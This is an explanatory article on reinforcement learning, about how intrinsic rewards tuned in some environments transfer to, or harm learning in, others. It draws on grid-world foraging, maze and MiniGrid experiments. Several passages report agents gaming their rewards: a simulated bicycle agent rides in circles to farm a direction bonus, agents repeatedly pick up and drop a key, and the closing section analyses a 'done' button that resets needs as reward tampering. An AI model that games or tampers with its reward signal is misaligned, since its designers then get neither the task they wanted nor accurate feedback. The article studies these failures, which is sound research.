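# How intrinsic rewards tuned for one set of environments fail in others

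## What a tuned intrinsic reward is and how its failure elsewhere is measured

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called the reward. An intrinsic reward is one that the program learns from even though it is not itself what the designer wants. For example, a delivery robot might get a bonus for visiting new places, although its owner cares only about parcels delivered. Such rewards can speed up learning or help a program that would otherwise get stuck. To tune the form and size of the bonus, a designer can try many candidates in some set of environments and keep the one that gives the best results there. Natural selection plausibly did something similar with hunger and curiosity. A reward chosen this way sometimes works in other environments too, but sometimes the program would have done better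 there without it.

### Agents, values and lifetimes

The learning program is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The probabilities of moving to each new state depend on the old state and the action, and are called the environment's dynamics. If the current state holds everything relevant to predicting the next one, this setup is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning.

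A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. An optimal policy collects the most reward on average, usually with later rewards counting a little less than earlier ones. A discount factor γ, often 0.99, sets how much less.

Rewards may arrive long after the actions that earned them, so many agents also learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward is still to come from each state. Q-learning, a common algorithm, keeps such an estimate for each state-action pair. After each step it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

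The value function is specific to one environment. It captures facts such as where the food is in a particular maze, so an agent that moves to another maze has to learn a new one. The reward function stays the same from maze to maze, which is why its fit to new environments matters so much. The agent's lifetime is all the time steps it spends in one environment. The designer scores the agent over the same steps in which it learns, so slow learning lowers the score even if the agent would eventually get everything right.

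### Judging behaviour and guiding it

In standard reinforcement learning, one reward function both scores the agent's behaviour and drives its learning. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) calls these purposes evaluation and guidance. A separate reward function can serve each purpose. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) gives the example of a chess program whose designer wants it to win as often as possible. A reward that arrives only at the end of the game gives the program little feedback, so the designer might also reward it for taking the opponent's queen. Winning is then the designer objective, the standard by which the designer judges the result, and the reward for taking the queen is an intrinsic reward.

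This differs from a more familiar worry in AI safety, that people cannot write down what they want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models that worry with a designer whose true preferences are too complex to specify, so the agent optimizes an approximation. Sorg's designer knows the objective exactly and could give it to the agent, but does better by giving it a different reward. The two problems overlap when the agent is used outside the environments its reward was designed for. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that designers check a reward against the training scenarios they have in mind, and that the same reward may produce unwanted behaviour elsewhere, such as on a new type of terrain. They therefore treat the reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in the context the designer wrote it for.

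The word "intrinsic" comes from psychology, where it describes doing something for its own sake, as when monkeys in Harry Harlow's 1950 study worked for hours at mechanical puzzles with no other reward. The computational usage is looser. In an evolved animal, even the pleasure of eating is only a predictor of reproductive success, so intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree.

### The optimal reward

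That last point belongs to Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, who also gave the tuning of rewards its standard definition. It needs a learning agent A, a set of candidate reward functions, a probability distribution P over environments, and a fitness function F that assigns a score to the history of a whole lifetime. Fitness here is the designer objective. Write J_P(R) for the average fitness of agent A when it learns from reward R in environments drawn from P:

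J_P(R) = average of F(h), where e is drawn from P and h is the history of A learning from R in e

The optimal reward for P, here R_P, is the candidate with the highest J_P.

In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid with boxes in two of the four corners, which makes six possible environments, all equally likely. To eat, it must walk to a closed box, open it, and eat on the very next step, while the lid is half open. Each meal adds one to fitness. In one version of the experiment, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so the agent cannot raise its fitness during the first half of its life. Singh and colleagues evaluated 54,000 reward functions. The best one rewarded the agent for eating, but it also gave a hungry agent a smaller penalty for seeing a half-open box (−0.01 a step) than for seeing anything else (−0.05). The agent therefore spent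 the first half of its life playing with the boxes, and by the time food appeared it knew the way to them. It ended with more fitness than any agent that learned from fitness alone. Other reward functions led agents to keep the boxes open even more of the time, but those agents did worse because they did not stop to eat.

If the candidates include fitness itself, the optimal reward by definition can never do worse than fitness used as the reward, because otherwise fitness would be the optimal reward. But this guarantee holds only on average over P and for agent A, since both are in the formula. It does not cover other distributions or learners.

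An earlier experiment in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) shows how closely a reward must be tuned. The agent gains fitness only by eating but cannot eat while thirsty. A penalty for thirst worked best at 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties around that value beat the best reward that ignored thirst. When the penalty was too large, agents stayed well watered but ate too little.

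### Two measures of failure

Now let the environments come from a different distribution, Q. J_Q(R) is the value of the designer objective that the agent achieves in Q when it trains there on reward R.

The transfer loss, J_Q(R_Q) − J_Q(R_P), is how much the designer loses in Q by reusing the old reward, R_P, instead of searching for a new one, R_Q. A stricter test is whether the old reward does harm, meaning that J_Q(R_P) is lower than J_Q(D), where D is the designer objective used directly as the reward. In that case the designer would have done better with no intrinsic reward.

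Suppose that in Q the agent scores as follows:

- 40 when it learns from the designer objective itself;
- 70 when it learns from the reward tuned in P;
- 90 when it learns from a reward tuned in Q.

The transfer loss is 20, but the old reward still helps, because it scores 30 points more than the plain objective. If the middle score had been 25, the transfer loss would be 65 and the old reward would do harm, scoring 15 points less than the plain objective. As long as D was among the candidates, any harm comes with a transfer loss at least as large, but a transfer loss alone doesn't show whether the reward does harm. A paper that reports only that a tuned reward "transfers" may have measured transfer loss or harm, but not both.

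Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, report all the numbers for a real case. Their agent looks for food in two small grid worlds, each with something it cannot model correctly. In Dark Room, its position sensor cannot tell two central squares apart. In Windy, a giant fan blows it away from the food, and its model cannot represent that the wind's direction depends on where the food is. The search for an intrinsic reward could combine a reward for eating, a reward or penalty for places where the agent's predictions go wrong, and a fading bonus for actions it has rarely tried. In both worlds, the search selected a heavy penalty for bad predictions.

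| Reward the agent learned from | Food per step in Dark Room | Food per step in Windy |
|---|---|---|
| Designer objective | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Tuned in Dark Room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Tuned in Windy | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |

The Dark Room reward has a transfer loss of 0.0024 in Windy, where it still more than doubles what the plain objective achieves. The Windy reward has a loss of −0.0001 in Dark Room. A true transfer loss cannot be negative, so either this is noise or the search in Dark Room stopped just short of the best reward. Sorg and colleagues call the result small and preliminary. The test is also easy because both worlds have one bad spot in the middle and a longer way round it, so the same aversion helps in both.

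### Four things that can change

"A different environment" can mean several things, and they threaten a tuned reward in different ways.

The task, meaning the designer objective F, can change. In a grid world that Sorg built, worms are easy to find and worth 0.04 each, while a fish is worth 1.0 but takes many steps to learn to catch, because the agent has to carry a worm to the water without eating it. If the agent's score counts for 25,000 steps, the best reward makes worms very attractive and fish very unpleasant, so the agent wastes no time fishing. At 26,000 steps, the best reward makes fish attractive and worms unpleasant. (Sorg notes that a longer horizon can equally be treated as a new objective or a new environment.) An agent that kept the 25,000-step reward through a much longer life would keep eating worms. By horizons of about 40,000 steps, even an agent with the plain objective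 does best by fishing, so given enough time the old reward would do harm in the strict sense.

A change in dynamics alters the results of actions but not the objective. In the experiment with the boxes, an open lid closes with probability 0.1 at each step, or after ten steps on average. Singh and colleagues chose that probability so that walking to the other box would be better than waiting at the first. If the lids closed sooner, waiting would be better, and a reward that made the agent run back and forth might lead it to eat less.

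New actions can let an agent earn intrinsic reward in ways that were impossible during the search. When food was available from the start, the best reward function in the box world gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 for each step with a lid half open. This was safe because lids stayed half open for only one step. If the agent had a way to hold a lid half open, it could collect that reward at every step without eating.

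Finally, the learner can change while its environment stays the same. Sorg found that the horizon at which fishing becomes worth rewarding gets longer as the agent takes more random actions, because those actions keep making it eat its bait. When Sorg, Singh and Lewis let a foraging agent plan far enough ahead to see the food from anywhere, no intrinsic reward could improve on the designer's objective. Bratman and colleagues state the general result that the optimal reward gains nothing over the designer's objective if the agent has no limitations in its environment. A tuned reward in effect corrects for a particular weakness, and a stronger learner given the same reward may no longer have that weakness.

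### Shaping rewards that leave the best policy alone

One family of added rewards carries much less of this risk. The background is a 1998 mishap in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it a small bonus for travelling in the right direction. They didn't penalize it for travelling in the wrong direction, so the agent rode in circles and collected the bonus on every lap.

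Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that rules this out. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, for instance a higher number nearer the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If a state has potential 0 and its neighbour has potential 5, moving to the neighbour earns a bonus of 5γ. Coming back earns −5, which is worth −5γ after one step of discounting, so the round trip nets zero. Over any longer path, the intermediate terms cancel in the same way, and the total depends only on where the agent starts and, less and less as time passes, on where it ends up. The bonus therefore cannot make one long-run plan better than another, so any policy that is optimal with the bonus is also optimal without it.

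Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) stress in *Calculus on MDPs* that this holds for any transition dynamics. A potential tuned in one environment therefore cannot change which policy is optimal in another. Extra actions make no difference either, because the potential depends only on states. If the task changes, the designer can add the old bonus to the new objective without changing which policy is best for that objective. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look optimal unless one assumes something further about the environment. Most intrinsic rewards are of that other kind, and relying on them requires assuming, roughly, that the new environment resembles the ones in which they were tuned.

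The protection covers only what the agent would do after learning perfectly. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that, for Q-learning and similar algorithms, adding the bonus is the same as starting the agent's value estimates at Φ instead of zero. The bonus is therefore an initial guess that experience gradually replaces. A bad guess can make learning very slow, so over a short lifetime the agent may score below one trained on the plain objective. This counts as harm by the measure above, even though the optimal policy is unchanged.

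The fading also limits how much shaping can help. In the box world with no early food, a shaping bonus for opening boxes would help only if its effect lasted more than 10,000 steps. An agent that cannot see or remember enough to ever learn the optimal policy needs a reward that permanently changes its behaviour, and Singh and colleagues argue that shaping cannot provide one. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023), most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses that, unlike shaping, can change the optimal policy.

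## A foraging agent whose best curiosity reward depends on its task

An intrinsic reward that changes the best policy helps only if the new behaviour suits the environment. In a second experiment in the paper that defined the optimal reward, Singh and colleagues raised an agent's food intake more than 370-fold by rewarding it mainly for variety and only slightly for eating. The same reward would leave the agent short of food in a world where food stays in one place. In later experiments on a similar grid, the best reward function encouraged variety in some tasks and penalised it in others.

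### Hidden food and a wrong model

The agent, drawn as a bird, lives on a 3 × 3 grid. Walls divide the grid into three horizontal corridors that join only at their left ends, and a worm lies at the right end of one of them. As soon as the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, chosen at random. Each worm eaten adds one to the bird's fitness, and a lifetime lasts 10,000 steps. The bird always knows its position and whether it is hungry, but it can detect a worm only when it is on the same square.

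The agent counts how often each action in each situation has led to each result, treats those frequencies as probabilities, and uses them to work out the best plan at every step. This method assumes that the current observation contains everything relevant to the future, which is false here. The worm cannot be in a corridor the bird has checked since its last meal, but the current observation doesn't show which corridors those are.

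Singh and colleagues searched among rewards of the form

reward = β_F × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. They call 1 − 1/c the inverse-recency feature. It is 0 for an action that the agent took on the previous step, 0.5 for one it last took two steps ago and 0.9 for one it last took ten steps ago. A bonus for new places fades once the agent has been everywhere. This one does not, because any action that the agent leaves alone for a while becomes rewarding again.

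| Reward | Weight on eating (β_F) | Weight on recency (β_c) | Worms eaten in a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The fitness-only agent does far worse than one that moves at random. Until it first eats, it rates all actions equally, so it wanders. Once it has eaten a worm, it has a record of food in only that square, so it keeps going back. Its estimate of the chance of food there falls with each visit that finds none, but never reaches zero and stays higher than its estimate for any other square. Singh and colleagues say that the model "hallucinates" about food. When Sorg ran the same comparison for 200,000 steps, the fitness-only agent ate fewer than two worms on average.

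The recency reward doesn't correct the bird's model, but it stops the model's error from trapping the bird. After a meal, the actions that would take the bird back to the same square have little recency value, so it heads for the corridors it has gone longest without visiting. It therefore searches systematically, whereas a random walker often turns round halfway along a corridor. The recency weight has to be large enough to outweigh the food that the model wrongly predicts. The eating weight can be small, but without it the bird's only reason to eat a worm on its own square would be that it had not done so recently.

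Sorg also tested an agent that tracks where the worm could still be and plans accordingly. It ate 0.115 worms per step, while the agent with the recency reward ate 0.075, about 65% as many, using a much simpler model.

### The same reward where food stays put

Suppose that the worms stop moving, and one square at the end of a corridor has a fresh worm at every step. Singh and colleagues did not test this case or do the arithmetic for it, but the arithmetic uses their formula and their best weights.

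If the bird stays on that square and eats at every step, it always repeats its previous action. Then c is 1, the recency term is 0, and the bird earns 0.147 per step.

Now let it follow a loop of n different actions that includes one meal. It last took each of those actions n steps ago, so the recency term is 0.989 × (1 − 1/n) at every step. The meal adds 0.147 once every n steps. The average reward per step is therefore

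0.989 × (1 − 1/n) + 0.147/n = 0.989 − 0.842/n

which rises with n.

| Behaviour | Steps per meal | Intrinsic reward per step | Meals in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and eat | 1 | 0.147 | 10,000 |
| Eat, then bump into a wall | 2 | 0.568 | 5,000 |
| Tour all three corridors, eating once | 17 | 0.939 | 588 |

The long tour earns the most intrinsic reward of the three and the least food, although it is a sensible way to look for a hidden worm. An agent with the plain objective would wander until it found the food and then stay there, because its model is correct in this world. It would eat nearly 10,000 worms, so the tuned reward is worse here than the plain objective.

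The agent can be drawn away from eating without foreseeing a whole loop, because any action it last took two or more steps ago earns at least 0.49 for recency alone, while another meal earns 0.147.

Looping beats staying whenever β_c is larger than β_F, whatever the length of the loop. In the original world, the best β_c was nearly seven times β_F, because the reward had to outweigh the agent's mistaken belief about where the food was. When the food is fixed, the agent has no such mistaken belief. How much food the agent loses also depends on how fast the food returns. If the square took 17 steps to refill, the agent would lose no food by touring the corridors.

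How well other kinds of curiosity work also depends on the environment. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) simulated an agent on a grid with ice, where it could not control its movements, and lava, which killed it. When rewarded for information, meaning an expected improvement in its predictions, the agent discovered more of the grid than under any other reward. But it kept returning to the ice to learn to predict its random slides, and often slid into the lava. When rewarded for control over what happens next, the agent never left its starting state and never died. The sum of the two rewards produced more discoveries per death than either alone. Mantiuk and colleagues conclude that none of these motivations is best everywhere. Their study is evidence about which reward suits which world, but not about transfer, because they specified the rewards by formula instead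 of tuning them in one world and moving them to another.

The reward that Singh and colleagues tuned in the box world has a similar hidden dependence. It encouraged the agent to open boxes because, in every environment used in the search, food came only from boxes. It also gave more for a meal if the other box was open (0.7 instead of 0.3 when food was available from the start of the agent's life). That suited a world where both boxes refill. An agent with the plain objective mostly waited beside one box until it closed, while the agent with the best reward moved between the two and ate more. But if one box were always empty, the agent would still earn the extra 0.4 per meal for keeping it open.

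### A curiosity weight that changes sign

The fixed-food example changes the dynamics but keeps the objective. *Reward Mapping for Transfer in Long-Lived Agents* (Guo, Singh and Lewis, 2013) changes the objective instead. Its 3 × 3 maze also has three corridors and food that moves after each meal, but this agent can see the food from anywhere. The agent also has a shelter to look after, which breaks with probability 0.1 at each step and stays broken until the agent repairs it just by returning.

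A task consists of two numbers: a bonus between 0 and 1 for eating, and a penalty between 0 and 1 for each step with a broken shelter. The agent should spend its time collecting food if the bonus is 1 and the penalty is 0, and should never leave the shelter if the bonus is 0 and the penalty is 1.

The agent knows both numbers and the rules of the maze, but it plans badly. Its planner, UCT, simulates many possible futures from the current state and compares their rewards. Guo and colleagues limited it to two steps ahead, and the food is often further away than that. To compensate, they added a single term to the task reward:

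θ × (1 − 1/n)

where n is the number of steps since the agent last visited its present location. A positive θ draws the agent towards places it has not visited lately, and a negative θ keeps it near places it has.

Guo and colleagues searched for the best θ in each of 100 tasks, which combined ten eating bonuses with ten shelter costs. The best values ranged from −1.00 to +0.90, with none between −0.58 and +0.30. At a shelter cost of 0.5, raising the eating bonus from 0.4 to 0.5 moved the best θ from −0.70 to +0.42. Intermediate values are presumably of little use because an agent that strays a short way from the shelter neither reaches the food nor keeps the shelter in repair. A small change in the designer's goals can therefore turn the best curiosity reward into a reward for staying close to home, even with the same maze and planner.

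### Carrying over the last task's reward

An agent that faces one task after another could keep the reward it has already tuned. To see whether this helps, Guo and colleagues generated 100 sequences of 200 tasks with random bonuses and costs. They ran the comparison with tasks that lasted 50, 200 or 500 steps on average, using four agents:

- The conventional agent plans with the task reward alone.
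- The non-transfer agent starts every task with θ at zero and adjusts it as it goes.
- The sequential-transfer agent adjusts θ in the same way, but starts each task with the value it had at the end of the last one.
- The reward-mapping agent also adjusts θ, but starts from a prediction of the best value for the new task.

The adjustments use an algorithm from Sorg's thesis, policy gradient for reward design. At each step, the algorithm uses the planner's simulations to estimate whether a slightly higher or lower θ would improve the task score, and moves θ a little in the better direction.

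The reward-mapping agent scored best at all three task lengths, and the conventional agent scored worst. Of the other two, the agent that carried over the old θ did better than the one that started again from zero when tasks averaged 50 steps, but worse when they averaged 500.

Longer tasks help the non-transfer agent because it has more time to find a good θ. The sequential-transfer agent also gets more time, but it then carries a more specialized θ into the next task. If that task requires the opposite behaviour, the agent can spend many steps undoing what it learned. Guo and colleagues report that the sequential-transfer agent's score per step fell as tasks got longer. In short tasks θ has less time to change, so the value the agent carries over is probably closer to a compromise between several tasks.

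Even in the long tasks, where the old reward was a worse starting point than zero, the sequential-transfer agent did better than the conventional one, partly because it could keep correcting θ. Guo and colleagues did not test an agent with θ fixed at its value from the previous task. Such an agent could not have recovered from starting with the wrong sign.

### Learning which reward suits which task

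The reward-mapping agent learns from experience which θ to use. When a task ends, it stores the task's bonus and cost along with the final θ. When a new task begins, it sets a starting θ by kernel regression, which averages the stored θ values and gives more weight to those from tasks with bonuses and costs similar to the new task's. The agent then keeps adjusting θ during the task.

After 50 tasks, the predictions followed the general trend of the best values but missed the sharp change of sign:

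| Eating bonus | Cost of broken shelter | Best θ | Predicted θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.70 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.60 | −0.30 |

Averaging over neighbouring tasks blurs a boundary like this one, so predictions near it can have the wrong sign. Overall, though, starting from a rough prediction worked better than starting from zero or from the last task's value. Its advantage over starting from zero shrank as tasks got longer, because the agent that started from zero had time to catch up. Using the map was also a better use of computing time than more planning. When Guo and colleagues compared agents that took equally long over each decision, the best always used the map.

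A second experiment also varied the dynamics, using a simulated computer network from Natarajan and Tadepalli's 2005 study of policy reuse. At each router, a separate agent decides which neighbour should receive the next packet. A router can hold only three packets and loses any that arrive when it is full. The objective combines fast delivery, few lost packets and low power use, with weights that differ from task to task. To vary the dynamics, Guo and colleagues divided the routers into three groups and changed the probability that a packet was heading for each group. They gave these probabilities to the map as extra inputs.

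The test tasks differed only in the objective, only in the dynamics, or in both. Reward mapping scored best in all three cases, and the conventional agent scored worst. Natarajan and Tadepalli's method, which picks a policy from a library of old ones and then improves it, came second when only the objective changed, which is the case they designed it for.

Guo and colleagues argue that rewards can carry over to new dynamics because they specify what an agent should do, not how to do it. This argument fits a general drive such as curiosity better than it fits the rewards in the network, where each router had a separate bonus for every combination of a packet's destination and the neighbour to send it to. A bonus for sending packets bound for one router through a particular neighbour is close to a direct instruction, and Guo and colleagues note that these bonuses can represent any policy. The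 experiment shows that an agent can learn to adapt detailed guidance to changes in traffic, but it is weaker evidence on whether a simple drive would still work after such changes.

A NeurIPS reviewer of *Reward Mapping for Transfer in Long-Lived Agents* wrote that success in practice would depend on good features for the map, and Guo and colleagues agreed. Other work has tried to reduce the reliance on hand-picked features. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports that some researchers have searched for reward functions with genetic programming. *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2016), by Guo, Singh and colleagues, used neural networks to learn reward bonuses for Atari games.

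Another reviewer complained more broadly that nobody had adequately compared tuned rewards with shaping rewards, which leave the best policy unchanged. An agent could learn a map from tasks to shaping rewards in the same way, and the reviewer wanted to see the two maps compared. Guo and colleagues cited earlier experiments by Sorg, Singh and Lewis in which shaping did worse than tuned rewards for agents that plan by looking ahead, but they agreed that a more careful comparison was still needed.

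The map also depends on a description of what has changed. In the maze it receives the eating bonus and the shelter cost, and in the network it receives the traffic probabilities too. If the food in the maze stopped moving, neither of the map's inputs would change, so the agent would start with the same θ and have to discover during the task that it no longer needed to explore.

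## Searched drives tested on an unseen task and an unseen shortcut

An intrinsic reward can help on a new task and still fail when the agent gains a single new action. Chase Metoyer found both results with the same reward in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (November 2026). The reward came from a search on two small puzzle tasks, and it helped agents learn a third task that the search never used. But when Metoyer changed one of the original tasks by adding an action that reset the agent's needs, agents with this reward learned less than agents with no intrinsic reward.

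### Four needs and twelve numbers

The tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds with rooms, doors and keys. The agent sees only a 7 × 7 patch of squares. It can turn left or right, move forward, pick up an object, drop it, or toggle a door or box open or shut. A seventh action, "done", has no effect. The agent earns the task reward only if it succeeds, and earns more the sooner it does.

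In DoorKey-8x8, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal square. In UnlockPickup, it has to pick up a box behind a locked door. An agent that moves at random rarely succeeds, so it gets little to learn from. Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page therefore recommends DoorKey-8x8 for experiments with curiosity.

Metoyer's intrinsic reward works rather like hunger. The agent has four needs: to see a new view, to pick something up, to drop something and to toggle something. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 and starts every episode (one attempt at the task) at 0.5. At each step, the need rises by its refill rate, which can be zero. If the matching event happens, the need falls by an amount called its relief. The agent's total drive is a weighted sum of the squared needs:

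V = w_view h_view² + w_pickup h_pickup² + w_drop h_drop² + w_toggle h_toggle²

where h is the size of a need and w its weight. The intrinsic reward for a step is V before the step minus V after it. If a need has a positive weight, the agent gains reward by relieving it and loses reward while it refills. Because the needs are squared, the same relief earns more when the need is high. A negative weight discourages the event instead.

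Metoyer ran two searches for good combinations of twelve numbers (four weights, four reliefs and four refill rates), with 120 candidates each. One search drew candidates at random, and the other used CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that draws candidates in generations and shifts each new generation towards the best of the earlier ones.

Metoyer scored each candidate by training agents on the sum of the task reward and the intrinsic reward. The agents learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a neural-network policy in small steps. Each candidate got three training runs per task, each with a different random seed, the number that determines the chance events in a run. The score was the learning-curve area, the agent's success rate averaged over all 2 million steps of training. An agent that switched from always failing to always succeeding halfway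 through would score about 0.5.

Metoyer posted the protocol to a public, time-stamped repository before the search began. The protocol fixed the comparisons, the seeds, and a rule for predicting what the extra action would do, so Metoyer could not choose the tests after seeing the results.

### Good scores that were partly luck

Each score came from only six runs, so luck could affect which candidate came first. Metoyer therefore retrained the best three candidates from each search with ten new seeds per task. The average score of the CMA-ES finalists fell from 0.69 to 0.56, while that of the random-search finalists rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Metoyer kept whichever finalist from each search did best on the new seeds.

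The fall may be a case of the winner's curse, or optimizer's curse. The entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes an illustration by James Smith and Robert Winkler in which three options are all worth exactly 0 and each estimate of their value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so a person who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With 120 such options, the highest estimate would average about 2.6. A tuned reward can therefore score lower after the search even if the environment stays the same. A designer who compares the reward's search score with its score in a new environment could mistake this drop for a failure to transfer.

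Results from three runs per task can depend heavily on luck. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, trained four algorithms 250 times in each of six simple environments with every combination of settings. They simulated thousands of smaller studies that used only some of those runs to choose settings and rank the algorithms. With three runs, the ranking was wrong 7% of the time in the easiest case and 54% of the time in the hardest. One reason is that many runs either succeed or fail outright. In a pole-balancing task, about 70% of one algorithm's runs scored around 20 and the rest around 250, so an average of three runs could fall almost anywhere between those scores. In the simulated control tasks of *CRAX* (2026), the 95% confidence interval with three seeds extended about 40% above and below the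 mean.

Tuning can even make performance worse when it selects settings that scored well by chance. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed large sets of experiments on tuning the settings of machine-learning programs. In about 10% of cases, the settings with the best validation score did worse on new data than the default or the first settings tried.

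But the winner's curse doesn't explain why the random-search finalists improved, since they too had the highest of 120 noisy scores. Metoyer suggested that the different seeds may have mattered, but didn't test this. All candidates in a CMA-ES generation shared the same seeds, and two of the three CMA-ES finalists came from the same generation, so one favourable set of seeds could have raised both scores. When Schneider and colleagues compared random search with two adaptive methods, which concentrate on promising settings, the adaptive methods lost performance to noise slightly more often but lost less when they did, so adaptive searches don't necessarily suffer more from noise.

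Metoyer's final comparisons used 20 more seeds for each reward and task, so lucky seeds in the search could not inflate them.

### What the search selected

The two winning rewards were quite different. The table lists their weights and the value of each for the first event of each kind, calculated from the formula with every need at its starting value.

| Event | Weight, CMA-ES | First event pays | Weight, random search | First event pays |
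|---|---|---|---|---|
| New view | 0.554 | 0.14 | 0.368 | 0.09 |
| Pickup | 0.632 | 0.16 | 0.039 | 0.01 |
| Drop | 0.966 | 0.24 | −0.106 | about 0 |
| Toggle | 0.406 | 0.10 | 0.399 | 0.10 |

In the CMA-ES reward, only the need for new views refills. The first pickup, drop and toggle each reduce their own need to zero for the rest of the episode, so later ones give no reward. The random-search reward also gives credit for only one toggle, and it gives almost no credit for pickups.

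Giving a reward only once has an advantage, as Metoyer found in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), a companion paper on a hand-designed reward. That reward has three needs, for new views, grasping objects and opening doors, all of which refill. When they refilled quickly, at 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 agents in DoorKey ended up repeatedly picking up and dropping the key, while none did at 1/160 per step. In the search, too, candidates whose pickup and toggle needs never refilled scored higher on average.

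Random search may have kept up with CMA-ES because only a few choices mattered. If a good reward mainly needs positive weights on pickups and toggles and no refill for either, about one random candidate in 16 qualifies, or seven or eight out of 120. Metoyer offers this as an untested explanation. Only one reward was selected from each search, so the experiment can't show which search method is better.

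### The held-out task

Metoyer tested transfer on KeyCorridorS3R2, a task not used in the search. The agent has to pick up a ball behind a locked door. According to Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor* page, the key is hidden in another room, and the agent's instructions don't specify which one.

For comparison, Metoyer also trained some agents on the task reward alone, others with an exploration bonus for views they had rarely seen in the current episode (episodic novelty), and others with the hand-designed satiation reward from the companion paper. Metoyer added every intrinsic reward to the task reward. A seed counts as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time at the end of training.

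| Intrinsic reward | Area on KeyCorridorS3R2 (held out) | Seeds solved there | Area on DoorKey-8x8 | Area on UnlockPickup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.457 | 4 of 20 | 0.837 | 0.349 |
| Random search | 0.298 | 0 of 20 | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| Episodic novelty | 0.064 | 0 of 20 | 0.603 | 0.006 |
| None (task reward alone) | 0.004 | 0 of 20 | 0.286 | 0.003 |
| Hand-designed satiation | 0.768 | 20 of 20 | 0.903 | 0.073 |

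The CMA-ES reward beat the random-search reward, episodic novelty and the task reward alone in all three pre-registered tests on the held-out task. It clearly did no harm there, since agents without it learned almost nothing. Its transfer loss is unknown, because nobody has run the search on KeyCorridorS3R2 itself. The satiation reward's lead of 0.311 shows that better rewards exist, but that reward wasn't available to the search. On this task, the satiation reward's grasping need responds only to keys, and its door need responds only to the door that was locked at the start, whereas the searched rewards count any object and any door.

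These task-specific events may not be the only reason for the lead. KeyCorridorS3R2 has several closed doors, and the agent may have to open one of them to reach the key. In the searched rewards, opening the first door uses up the toggle need, which leaves nothing to draw the agent to the locked one. The satiation reward's door need keeps growing until the locked door opens. If this is right, rewarding only one toggle, which suited tasks with one door, became a weakness in a task with several. Metoyer did not test this explanation, and the saved records don't include when agents opened doors. The experiment also changed two things at once: which events count and whether the door need refills.

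On UnlockPickup, the hand-designed satiation reward counts any object and any door. Agents using it solved the task on only one seed and scored far below those using the CMA-ES reward, so designing a reward by hand did not guarantee good results either.

The CMA-ES reward showed no advantage over the random-search reward in tests on the two training tasks, and the random-search reward had scored slightly higher on the fresh seeds used to choose the winners. But the CMA-ES reward was better by 0.159 on the held-out task, so rewards that look equally good in the selection environments can perform differently in others. The CMA-ES reward's larger bonus for pickups may have helped in a task where the agent has to search for the key, but the two rewards differ in so many ways that the experiment can't isolate the cause.

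Metoyer used only one held-out task and selected it partly for its difficulty. For each of four candidates, the better of task reward alone and episodic novelty had to score between 0.05 and 0.85 in a trial. Only KeyCorridorS3R2 qualified, with a score of 0.053. All three tasks are small grid worlds with keys and locked doors, and Metoyer used a single learner with one set of parameters. The result is good evidence that a searched reward can transfer to a related task, but it provides little evidence about tasks with a different structure.

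### A button that satisfies every need

For the second test, Metoyer went back to DoorKey-8x8 and changed only the "done" action, which had no effect during the search, so that it set all four needs to zero. Using this action is reward tampering, which means raising the reward signal by interfering with how it is computed or with its inputs. Here the agent changes the needs that go into the formula and leaves the formula itself alone.

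The formula shows why this pays. When every need is zero, V is zero, so the reward for pressing the button is

V before − V after = V before − 0 = V before

At the start of an episode, each need is 0.5 and its square is 0.25. For the CMA-ES reward, the first press therefore pays

0.25 × (0.554 + 0.632 + 0.966 + 0.406) ≈ 0.64

This is the maximum intrinsic reward the agent can collect in an episode. The rewards add up to V at the start minus V at the end, because the intermediate values of V cancel. V cannot fall below zero when all the weights are positive, so the total cannot exceed 0.64. The agent would normally have to find new views, pick up the key, drop it and open the door to earn that much.

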